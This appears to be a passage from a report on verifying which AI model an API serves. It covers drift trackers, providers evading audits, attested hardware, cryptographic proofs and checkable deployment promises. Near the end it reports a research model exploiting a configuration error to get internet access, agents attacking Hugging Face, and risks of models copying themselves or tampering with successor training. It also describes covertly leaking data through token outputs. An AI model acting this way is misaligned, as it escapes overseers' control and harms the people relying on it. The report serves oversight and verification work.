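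The B3IT trial counted a change only if the average difference from the reference answers stayed below a limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four. If each of the five prompts has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model would exceed the limit only when each prompt gave the same answer three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The trial made about 1,200 checks, covering 53 endpoints over 23 days, so about one would exceed the limit by chance, but four days in a row at the same endpoint would be extremely unlikely.

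Waiting to confirm a change means that short faults aren't counted. The faulty instructions that reached Grok in July 2025 were live for 16 hours, so a four-day rule would have discarded them as noise. A monitor can keep one list of brief anomalies for someone to review and another of confirmed changes.

#### Dating a change

Frequent checks can narrow down when a change happened. The researchers' hourly requests showed that on 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. The new rule produced an error message, so one failed request was enough to detect it.

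A shift in probabilities takes longer to detect. Logprob tracking compares the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them. After a change, the distance between the two groups grows as new replies fill the later group. It usually peaks after a day, when the earlier group entirely predates the change and the later group entirely follows it. The alarm may therefore come hours late, but the tester can often use the boundary between the groups at the peak to date the change to within an hour or two. Daily checks can date a change to within a day at best.

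### Public trackers

Several public projects rerun a benchmark every day and post the scores. This method works on any model that answers questions, including those without logprobs, but it can miss small changes. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article about one such tracker, reports that with a daily sample of 50 programming tasks, a score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as a significant change, so a single bad day is very weak evidence that the model has changed. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400.

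GardenBench, which interns at Canada's Investigative Journalism Foundation developed with a University of Toronto researcher, tests 16 models on about 100 everyday questions, such as naming a bird from a photograph. A full run costs about $50, so the most expensive models don't run daily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found that scores changed enough from day to day to alter the models' ranking, and suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. Their data don't establish this, because models with averages as close as GPT-5.6 Sol's 73% and GPT-5.5's 72% would often swap places by chance alone.

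During a trial run of GardenBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The timing suggests that GardenBench may have detected the change, but a single slight dip could also be ordinary variation.

LiveNerf, a tracker for Claude Opus 5.5, was designed with much more care about what it can detect. Its developer describes the first month in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026). He tried 2,336 questions four times each and found that the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. Like prompts with one clear winner, such questions are poor at revealing a small change in the model. He kept 78 on which the model was inconsistent and has asked them every day since 24 September, using a fixed version of Claude Code.

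Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. These differences did not meet the standard for a change set in advance. The smallest drop the tracker could reliably detect over ten days was about 6.6 percentage points, so the results are good evidence against a large decline in the tested skills but weak evidence against a small one.

NinjaHawk also tested the tracker by making deliberate changes. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium cut accuracy by 4.2 points (±3.9) and output tokens by 26%. Low effort cut tokens by 62%. Token counts would therefore be a better indicator than accuracy of a change like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. When he substituted the older Opus 5, the tracker could not reliably tell the two models apart by accuracy. He concludes that the tracker should not be used to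 claim that no such swap has occurred.

The questions also need checking. A reviewer who checked 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. He left the panel unchanged because removing questions halfway through would have changed the measurement.

Cost is the other obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues say that DailyBench, an earlier tracker, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

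### Finding the cause

When results change, the tester should first check their own software. An update to the test program or a library can change the prompts or how the program reads the answers. Running the same tests on a downloaded model that the tester keeps fixed will reveal this, because that model's results will shift too.

A new system prompt often changes the input token count the provider reports for an unchanged request. If the app's answers change while the API's stay the same, the cause is probably in the app.

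A router can send some requests to a different model and leave the rest alone. The logprobs of the replies then form two clusters, one in the old position and one in a new position, and averaging over all the replies hides this split. During Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, most replies in a test would have looked normal even in the worst hour.

When a host changes its hardware or inference software, many of its models tend to change at about the same time, while the same models at other hosts do not. Sometimes the pattern indicates which component changed. At the host Chutes, for example, one model's tokens changed but their probabilities stayed exactly the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

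New weights are the best explanation when one model changes on many kinds of prompt and none of the other signs appear. If the weights are public, a model equality test against the original can support this explanation. With a closed model, an outsider can rarely rule out the serving stack as the cause, and the provider's changelog may be the only way to settle the question.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly one model's evaluations steered an AI agent's preferences, using the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation", which overstates the evidence. Eight runs are enough to show that the results differ, but a new safety filter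 could also have caused the difference, as could a small change in format that stopped the researchers' software from reading the answers. A result of exactly zero in every run is a good reason to check the raw replies.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model ID whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update, but the answers still drifted. One component of the bias halved while a related one stayed the same. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary care, and how often it reasoned before answering changed. These results don't establish whether Anthropic broke its promise, because changes elsewhere in the serving stack could have caused them.

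### Whether a change matters

A sensitive test can detect a change without showing whether it matters. Logprob tracking may detect a single step of fine-tuning that makes no difference to any user, while a change confined to one subject may matter a great deal but barely move an overall score.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes calibrating a behavioural test like a laboratory scale. The tester first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, and then with copies altered by known amounts. If the test later finds no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed.

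Kaplan tried this on two small open models by fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The test measured, among other things, whether the model would seek more resources than its task needed, accept being shut down and refuse harmful requests. It could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the questions would not have shown this.

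One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the share of harmful advice reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share grew. A benchmark that always has reasoning on could therefore miss a harmful change that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. A one-token monitor may instead raise an alarm over a change that customers who leave reasoning on never notice.

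## Providers that evade audits, and proof from hardware

Every test described so far assumes that the tester gets the same service as other customers. But a provider with something to hide can treat auditors differently, which researchers call audit evasion.

### How a provider could treat auditors differently

Besides recognising a test by its prompts, a provider could recognise the tester's account, perhaps from a university email address or a researcher's name on the payment card. It could then answer the tester's requests with the genuine model and everyone else's with a cheaper one.

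A provider can also answer most requests with the genuine model and a random selection of the rest with a substitute, so that the difference is hard to tell from chance. It can stop returning logprobs, which prevents the most sensitive measurement. Providers can have legitimate reasons for this, such as making a model harder to copy, so missing logprobs aren't evidence of cheating. A provider can even imitate a fingerprint in practice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a weak model to fool fingerprinting audits.

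Something similar has happened with advertising. Meta's Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search the company's advertisements by keyword. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they turned up, so the regulators' searches understated the problem. This was cheaper than verifying every advertiser.

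A provider can also serve auditors a different model than other customers get without intending to deceive anyone. Companies run A/B tests, in which a random share of accounts gets a new version, and they often release updates one region at a time. An auditor in Paris and a customer in Texas may therefore get different models for a week.

To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to find out what the difference depends on. Suppose five known auditors and five people with no connection to them send the same prompts from the same city on the same day. If the provider assigns each account to one of two versions at random, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all the auditors get one version and everyone else gets the other. An A/B test would be a poor explanation for that result. But the auditors' accounts might share some other feature, such as a research discount, that put them in a separate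 group for an innocent reason.

### When only some answers come from the substitute

Testers call it dilution when a substitute model answers only a fraction of the requests to a service. Dilution is much harder to detect than full substitution.

Suppose a model asked to flip a coin answers "heads" 50% of the time, and a substitute does so 70% of the time. If the provider uses the substitute for every answer, the gap is 20 percentage points, and a tester needs about 93 answers each from the API and a trusted copy of the model to detect it four times in five. If the provider uses the substitute for one answer in ten, the API answers "heads" 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52% of the time. The gap is then ten times smaller, and the tester needs about 9,800 answers from each, roughly a hundred times as many. If the provider uses the substitute for one answer in a hundred, the tester needs almost a million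 from each.

In general, if the substitute gives a fraction *ε* of the answers, the gap shrinks in proportion to *ε* and the sample size needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*².

The cost grows more slowly if a single answer can give the substitute away. Let *q* be the chance that one of the substitute's answers is something the genuine model would almost never write. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* shows that the number of requests needed to see at least one such answer is at most

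*m* = ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*)

where *δ* is the chance of missing the substitute that the tester will accept. If *q* is 0.4 and *δ* is 5%, the tester needs 8 requests for full substitution and 75 for 10% dilution. That is about ten times as many, not a hundred. The genuine model must produce such answers very rarely, though. To keep false alarms below 5% over 75 requests, its rate has to be below about 0.07%.

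The paper's own tool, IRIS, sends an endpoint requests for random digits and strings. When the models involved were clearly different commercial ones, it typically needed about 64 requests to detect 5% dilution, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. Closely related models are harder to tell apart, and the researchers classed 54 of the 272 pairs they tried as too similar for this approach. On the other pairs, a fixed test of 80 requests detected 30% dilution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of undiluted cases.

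Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for telltale answers in ordinary text instead. Their method needs the reference weights, which it uses to score each answer by how surprising its tokens are:

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>*t*</sub>²)

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise of token *t* (its negative log probability), *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprise expected at that point under the model's own probabilities, and *σ*<sub>*t*</sub>² is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer from the genuine model scores near zero.

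Honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and these choices shift all of a host's scores together. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature at which the scores in the batch average about zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, they run the genuine model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

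The new method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. In simulated audits of 200 requests with 10% dilution, it had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The MMD test and the rank-based test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the short-answer trials. Each audit with the new method cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics chip.

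The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model at the same size. When the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, the test flagged this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. A host would save little computing power from the swap, so the weakness matters less to a customer worried about cost-cutting than to a regulator who needs to know the exact version. The test also failed to flag 4-bit copies on short answers. It flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

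All these calculations assume that the provider chooses which requests to send to a substitute model without regard to who sent them. If it always gives the auditor the real model, sending more requests won't reveal the substitution.

### The case against software-only tests

Cai and colleagues tested the usual methods against providers that try to evade detection by serving quantized copies, mixing in answers from a substitute model, recognising benchmark questions or limiting what the API reveals. Methods based on text alone did badly. Classifiers, benchmark scores and the model equality test could not reliably detect quantized copies, and the equality test's power fell to chance when a substitute model gave 20% of the answers. Requiring outputs to match exactly with random sampling turned off could not identify a cheating provider, because no API passed.

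Logprobs were more informative, but many APIs don't return them, and the values differ between chips and inference programs even with the same weights. Cai and colleagues concluded that software-only methods are unreliable and that trusted hardware is a better solution.

This is compatible with the success of logprob tracking, which detected a single step of fine-tuning, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a token's logprob averages −0.50 on the tester's machine. On the host's chips, the same weights average −0.53 and a quantized copy averages −0.54. If the host switches to the quantized copy in March, a monitor that has tracked the endpoint since January would record a move from −0.53 to −0.54. The host's hardware didn't change, so it can't explain the move. A tester who compares the host with the reference machine measures a gap of 0.04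 but can't tell that 0.03 of it is a harmless hardware difference.

The studies therefore conflict much less than they appear to. Logprobs are good evidence that an endpoint has changed, but weaker evidence of which model it served originally. Monitoring for changes would never detect a host that had served the quantized copy from the first day. Cai and colleagues' conclusion is too broad if it is meant to cover detecting changes, but it is sound for proving a model's identity, at least when the difference is as small as quantization. Both methods also fail if the provider recognises the test or returns invented logprobs.

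Later work has weakened the conclusion about text. The model equality test failed at 20% dilution in 2025, but Mei and colleagues, using better statistics, can often detect 10%. Better statistics still can't show what a provider serves to people who aren't testing it.

### What outsiders can do

Testers can make their requests look ordinary by using real conversations, as Zhu and colleagues do in the rank-based test. Mei and colleagues add code and mathematics problems. The account's activity should look ordinary too, because a new customer who sends 200 unrelated questions in ten minutes and never returns doesn't resemble most users.

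Spreading the requests over many accounts with different owners, payment methods and networks is safer, because the provider can't easily link them. If the provider has an independent 90% chance of recognising each account, there is about a 65% chance that it fails to recognise at least one of ten. Recruiting volunteers who already use the service is better than creating accounts, because their history is real. Some providers' terms of service may forbid multiple accounts, so the auditor should check them first.

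A tester can check for evasion by sending the same prompts from an account in the auditor's name and from volunteers' accounts. If the provider treats all the accounts alike, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. This comparison works for closed models because it needs no reference weights. It fails if the provider also recognises the volunteers.

Donated logs almost entirely avoid the risk that the provider will recognize the audit. Users give the auditor conversations they had before the audit began, when the provider had no reason to single them out. For a model with public weights, the auditor could score the answers with a method like that of Mei and colleagues, which needs only one answer to each prompt. For a closed model, the auditor can send the donated prompts again and compare the new answers with the old ones, though an ordinary update in between could also explain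 a difference.

People who suspect a problem are more likely to donate logs, and a donor could edit the text. Logs of app conversations lack the system prompt and exact settings, so even the genuine model's answers may look strange. The auditor also has to remove names and other private details, which sometimes removes the words that prompted an unusual answer.

### Hiding which answers count

A regulator that can impose a procedure on the provider has another way to make cheating harder. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of whether a model approves applicants from two groups at similar rates. Suppose the regulator sends 200 cases from each group, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit. A provider that knows which cases count can pass by changing only two answers.

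The regulator could plant test cases whose true answers it already knows, for example because an ordinary user had submitted them through the public API. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and can't recognise the *k* planted cases, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With two changed answers out of 400 and 20 planted cases, the regulator catches the provider only about 10% of the time.

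Godinot and colleagues' protocol hides the 400 cases among a larger number, say 4,000. The provider answers all of them and sends the regulator a digest, a short code that prevents it from changing the answers later. The regulator then fetches 400 answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which 400 the regulator will check, it has to make the whole set look fair enough that almost any 400 answers would pass. If the model approves about half the applicants and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing, it has to change roughly 180 of the 4,000 answers. The regulator then catches it about 60% of the time using the 20 planted cases.

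The protocol does not stop a provider from answering all 4,000 cases with a fairer model than the one its customers use. Only the planted cases can reveal this substitution, provided their known answers came from the normal service.

### Attested hardware

The remaining methods produce evidence that the provider's computers used a particular model. All of them need the provider's cooperation, or a regulator with the power to demand it.

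A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Some of Nvidia's graphics chips have one that is large enough to run language models. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software and weights are running. An attested endpoint would work like this:

1. The provider lets reviewers inspect the serving software and publishes hashes of the software and the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file gives a different code.

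2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates the hash of the software as it loads, and the software calculates the hash of the weights.

3. The hardware signs both hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement also includes a random number from the customer, so that the provider can't reuse an old one, and an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area.

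4. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.

5. The customer encrypts the request with the key from the statement. No other machine can decrypt it, so the provider can't divert the request to a cheaper model elsewhere.

If all the checks pass, the customer knows that the published software, running the weights with the published hash, handled this request. The customer never needs to see the weights, so the method suits closed models. A hash shows whether two parties are using the same model, but not whether the model is any good or who made it. A regulator could test a model and publish its hash, and every customer could then check that they were getting that model. This would defeat audit evasion, but only for customers whose software makes the check. If the provider offers attestation only to auditors,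 customers still can't check which model they are getting.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the reviewers who inspected the software, and the protection of a machine in the provider's own building. Cankaya argues that rival countries are unlikely to accept this, because each would have to trust hardware vendors to withstand foreign governments, and even their own. The argument appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Cankaya also doubts that any seal or sensor will soon protect unguarded hardware against a highly capable attacker. A customer worried only about a host cutting costs can reasonably accept these risks.

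An attestation covers only what the hardware hashed. It doesn't cover a router or safety classifier on another machine, or a system prompt that the provider adds later. The provider can include the system prompt in the attested software, but then has to publish a new hash whenever it edits the prompt. The attestation also can't show what the provider's other servers are running, so it can't confirm that a model is off everywhere.

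*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that running models this way reduces performance by about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. It describes the choice of hardware as a bigger obstacle, because many providers use other chips, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Huawei's Ascend, and would have to redesign their systems at great expense.

### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it reveals nothing about them but prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it from the stated input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The customer has to trust only the mathematics and whoever confirmed that the commitment belongs to the right model.

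Full cryptographic proofs take too much computation to be practical for a chatbot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. One system, zkLLM, took around 15 minutes to produce a single proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Such systems also require whole-number arithmetic, which modern AI chips handle inefficiently.

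#### Proving a random sample

Guo and colleagues propose demanding proofs for only a few requests. The server records the model's raw scores for the possible tokens as it answers each request, and commits to them. After receiving an answer, the auditor can ask for a proof. The server then proves how far its scores were from those the committed weights would give in exact arithmetic for the same tokens. Rounding on ordinary chips produces small distances, a different model produces much larger ones, and lower precision spreads the distances out. Honest servers therefore pass even though their calculations are never exactly repeatable.

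Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each proof exposes a false answer only 1% of the time but never accuses an honest server. The auditor needs about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching the provider, or about 30,000 if the provider cheats on 1% of requests. If *ε* is the fraction of requests the provider cheats on, the number of proofs grows with 1/*ε* rather than 1/*ε*², because one failed proof is enough to show cheating. A large service answers so many requests a day that proving a few thousand adds almost nothing to its costs. The prototype slowed the server by about 1%.

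The method can also catch a provider that charges for more hidden reasoning tokens than the model used, which can't be detected from the answer. But Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditor's requests from other people's, an assumption that also weakens ordinary tests. Letting any customer demand a proof after receiving an answer would largely fix this, since the provider couldn't tell in advance which answers would be checked. The proof covers whatever input the provider declares, including any hidden system prompt, so the auditor has to check that the input contains nothing undisclosed.

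#### Checking random paths

Anchuri and colleagues' method needs less computation because it checks only a small part of each calculation. Each layer of a neural network computes numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. The server records all the activations for a request and commits to them. The customer's software then picks one number in the output at random and requests the activations and weights used to compute it. It checks the arithmetic, picks one of those activations at random, and repeats the check one layer back until it reaches the input.

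The check has to follow a whole path because two models' activations often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so checking a single random unit would miss many false answers. It would be hard for a server running a different model to produce activations that agree with the committed weights all the way back to the customer's input.

This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Anchuri and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and the test always detected models that behaved very differently from the committed one. They also tried several ways of forging the activations, and none worked. These results are encouraging, but the resistance to forgery is a conjecture supported by experiments and hasn't been proven mathematically.

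The protocol also guarantees less than a full proof does. It shows that the server did not use a *substantially* different model, but it cannot rule out a lightly quantized copy or a small amount of fine-tuning. Each run reveals some weights and activations, which a company with a secret model is unlikely to accept. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding secrecy, which would add some overhead. For now, the protocol best suits hosts of open models.

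The same paper describes a protocol for two servers that give different answers to one request. A referee asks both for intermediate results and keeps halving the calculation until it finds the first step on which they disagree, then checks that step. For a calculation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The protocol requires one of the two servers to be honest. Both also need the model's weights, which in practice rules out most closed models.

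### Committing to a data centre's traffic

Attestation and proofs cover the requests or servers that the provider submits. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre and choosing afterwards what to check. They designed the system for international agreements on AI, in which the two sides might be rival governments.

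Engineers would install a device on every cable between the computers and the outside world. To keep the provider from hiding messages in the traffic, the device first overwrites the optional parts of each packet's header with random values that both sides helped to generate, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry a signal. It then hashes the contents. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the provider keeps the data.

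Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the provider must supply the matching data. Any change to the data would change the hash, so the provider can't substitute a better-looking conversation. The data goes to a sealed facility, where computers rerun the requests on the declared model and report only whether the answers match. If the provider had used an undeclared model for 1% of its exchanges, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The provider couldn't tell which requests would be audited, because the inspector chooses from real customers' traffic after the answers have gone out. An undeclared system prompt would also be hard to hide, since the rerun would not normally reproduce the answers without it.

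Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable, let the provider see everything that goes to the inspector and let each side check the other's part of the device. Both sides have to trust the guards and sensors that ensure there is no other way out of the building. They also have to trust the sealed facility, where the working draft on low-trust verification proposes using duplicate computers to check one another's results.

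Whoever does the rerun has to distinguish cheating from the small differences between chips. Cankaya and colleagues point out that rerunning a request on the same hardware and software, with the same batch of requests, can already reproduce the answer exactly. They add that DeepSeek has published software for its V4 models that keeps results the same whatever else the server is processing. A provider would need to log these conditions for every request.

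Hashing the traffic cannot reveal a data centre that the company has not declared. It also can't directly detect a model that runs inside the building and sends nothing out, so it would miss some internal deployment. The most serious leak is through the model's answers. If the rerun tolerates small differences, a provider could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. A centre with 200,000 graphics chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. That would be a serious problem for a treaty against secret training, but it matters much less for checking which model answered the public.

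Nobody has yet demonstrated the device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical data-centre link. They expect a hardware demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Even a working system would produce some mismatches when nobody had cheated, for example after a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory. The working draft warns that a cheating provider could dismiss real violations as such faults, and that an inspector who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how much more the provider must disclose when a check fails.

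## Which deployment commitments outsiders can check

AI companies have made most of their public promises about models without offering attested hardware or recorded traffic as proof, so whether outsiders can check a promise depends mostly on its content. Anyone with an account can find out if a company still sells a model it claims to have withdrawn. But if a company secretly keeps training a model, the answers customers receive may show no sign of it.

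### Sorting promises by the evidence they need

| Promise | Who can check it | Evidence of a breach | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report before release | Anyone | A dated answer from the model, and no report on that date | Whether the report is accurate |
| Withdraw a model from sale | Anyone with an account | One authenticated answer after the deadline | Whether the model is off on closed channels |
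| Block a stated kind of request | Anyone with an account | One authenticated answer of the banned kind, from a channel the promise covers | How often the block fails |
| Give notice of changes | Researchers with saved answers or logprobs | A confirmed drift alarm, and no notice | Whether the weights or the serving stack changed |
| Apply no hidden restrictions | Researchers with a comparison model | A gap in paired tests that difficulty can't explain | Whether the company intended it |
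| Pause training | Inspectors inside the company | Job records, saved weights or power data from the pause | Whether training went on at an undeclared site |
| Limit internal deployment | Inspectors inside the company | Staff logins and requests from internal software | Use on systems the inspectors don't know about |
| Keep customers from a banned use | Inspectors with the customer's records | The customer's own logs | Use that the customer did not log |

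Even in easy cases, whether outsiders can check a promise depends on its wording. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report. Google replied that the release was experimental. Nobody disputed the dates, only whether an experimental release counts as a release. A company that wants outsiders to check a promise should state the channel, the group of users and the date it covers.

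### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the authorities on request, inform businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

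The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no outside tester has. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a model's documentation and any further information it needs. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and ask for access through an API or by other means, including source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines, and gave providers another year to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

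A drift alarm alone could not show a breach of these rules, because the Act doesn't require a provider to tell the public about every change. The alarm could be a sign that the documentation is out of date, but only the authorities can ask to see it.

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a code of practice under the Act. It commits them to give the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market. The companies share most of the contents only with the office. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if a new integration increases the risk. OpenAI therefore first decides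 whether a change matters, and the AI Office can dispute that decision.

The Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, mainly those it classes as high-risk, but not for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines fill part of the gap. If a developer trains its own model further, the result is normally still legally the same model, though the developer has to update the documentation. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>.

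An outsider can't tell from a model's answers whether further training has crossed the legal threshold. Logprob tracking can detect training far below the threshold, and a large training run might leave the answers to a tester's prompts nearly unchanged. The Commission would need the training records to apply the threshold.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including summarising in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.

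When a model arrives under a new name, anyone can check whether the developer has published the report that SB 53 requires. If customers are getting answers from the model and the developer's website has no report, the developer may have broken the law. A change under an old name is much harder to judge, because SB 53 does not say how large a modification must be to require a new report. Each large developer must instead explain in its published safety framework how it decides this. The developer makes the decision first, and California's attorney general can challenge it in court. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, which can reach $1 million per violation.

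A good drift monitor would probably have detected each of OpenAI's 2026 updates to chat-latest, but outsiders could not have told from its alarms whether any update was substantial under OpenAI's own criteria. They could judge this only if a developer adopted criteria that outsiders can measure, such as a gain of ten percentage points on a named cybersecurity benchmark. A tester could then run the benchmark before and after the alarm, and a jump of fifteen points with no report would be good evidence of a breach.

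SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This matters for promises that outsiders can't test. A company that falsely claimed to have paused a dangerous training run might be breaking the law, even if it had no obligation to pause.

### OpenAI's pause in training

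According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The article summarises OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

No API test could confirm that pause, because training changes weights that customers can't reach until the company releases them, often months later. An outsider who queried OpenAI's API throughout those eleven days would have got the same answers whether or not the training had stopped.

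Outsiders also heard about the pause late. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) is dated 27 September, a week after the pause began. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October. IANS reported that OpenAI had also paused the use of its most capable models with tools, which EconoTimes does not mention. Without a list of the jobs that OpenAI stopped, outsiders cannot tell which models those were or what employees could still do with them.

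Electricity data or satellite images would be poor evidence of whether OpenAI had paused. They might show that a data centre was idle, but OpenAI could have used the chips freed by a pause to serve customers or train smaller models, which would have kept power use high.

Outside evidence supports part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and reported that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Reuters found that Brotli's developers had since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI did serious security testing around that time, but hardly any evidence about training, which could have continued elsewhere.

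An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could check fairly quickly whether a training run had stopped. Large training runs save a copy of the weights at regular intervals so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a run normally saved a copy every hour, a complete stop of eleven days would leave a gap of about 264 copies. The inspector could check that gap against each cluster's job records and power use. Someone could falsify one of these records, but making all three agree would be much harder.

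OpenAI had already reported a two-week training pause in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted then. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An inspector could check compliance exactly by looking for any run that continued for more than an hour after a detection that staff hadn't shown to be a false alarm, but outsiders can only read the rule.

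### Models that only employees use

Internal deployment is harder to oversee than a public release because there are no customers to report problems. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks arise at this stage, for example if a model sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampers with the training of its successor. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such testing could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

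OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. If the company trains a model further after such an evaluation, the published results describe a version that customers can't use. Comparing hashes of the tested and released versions would show whether they match.

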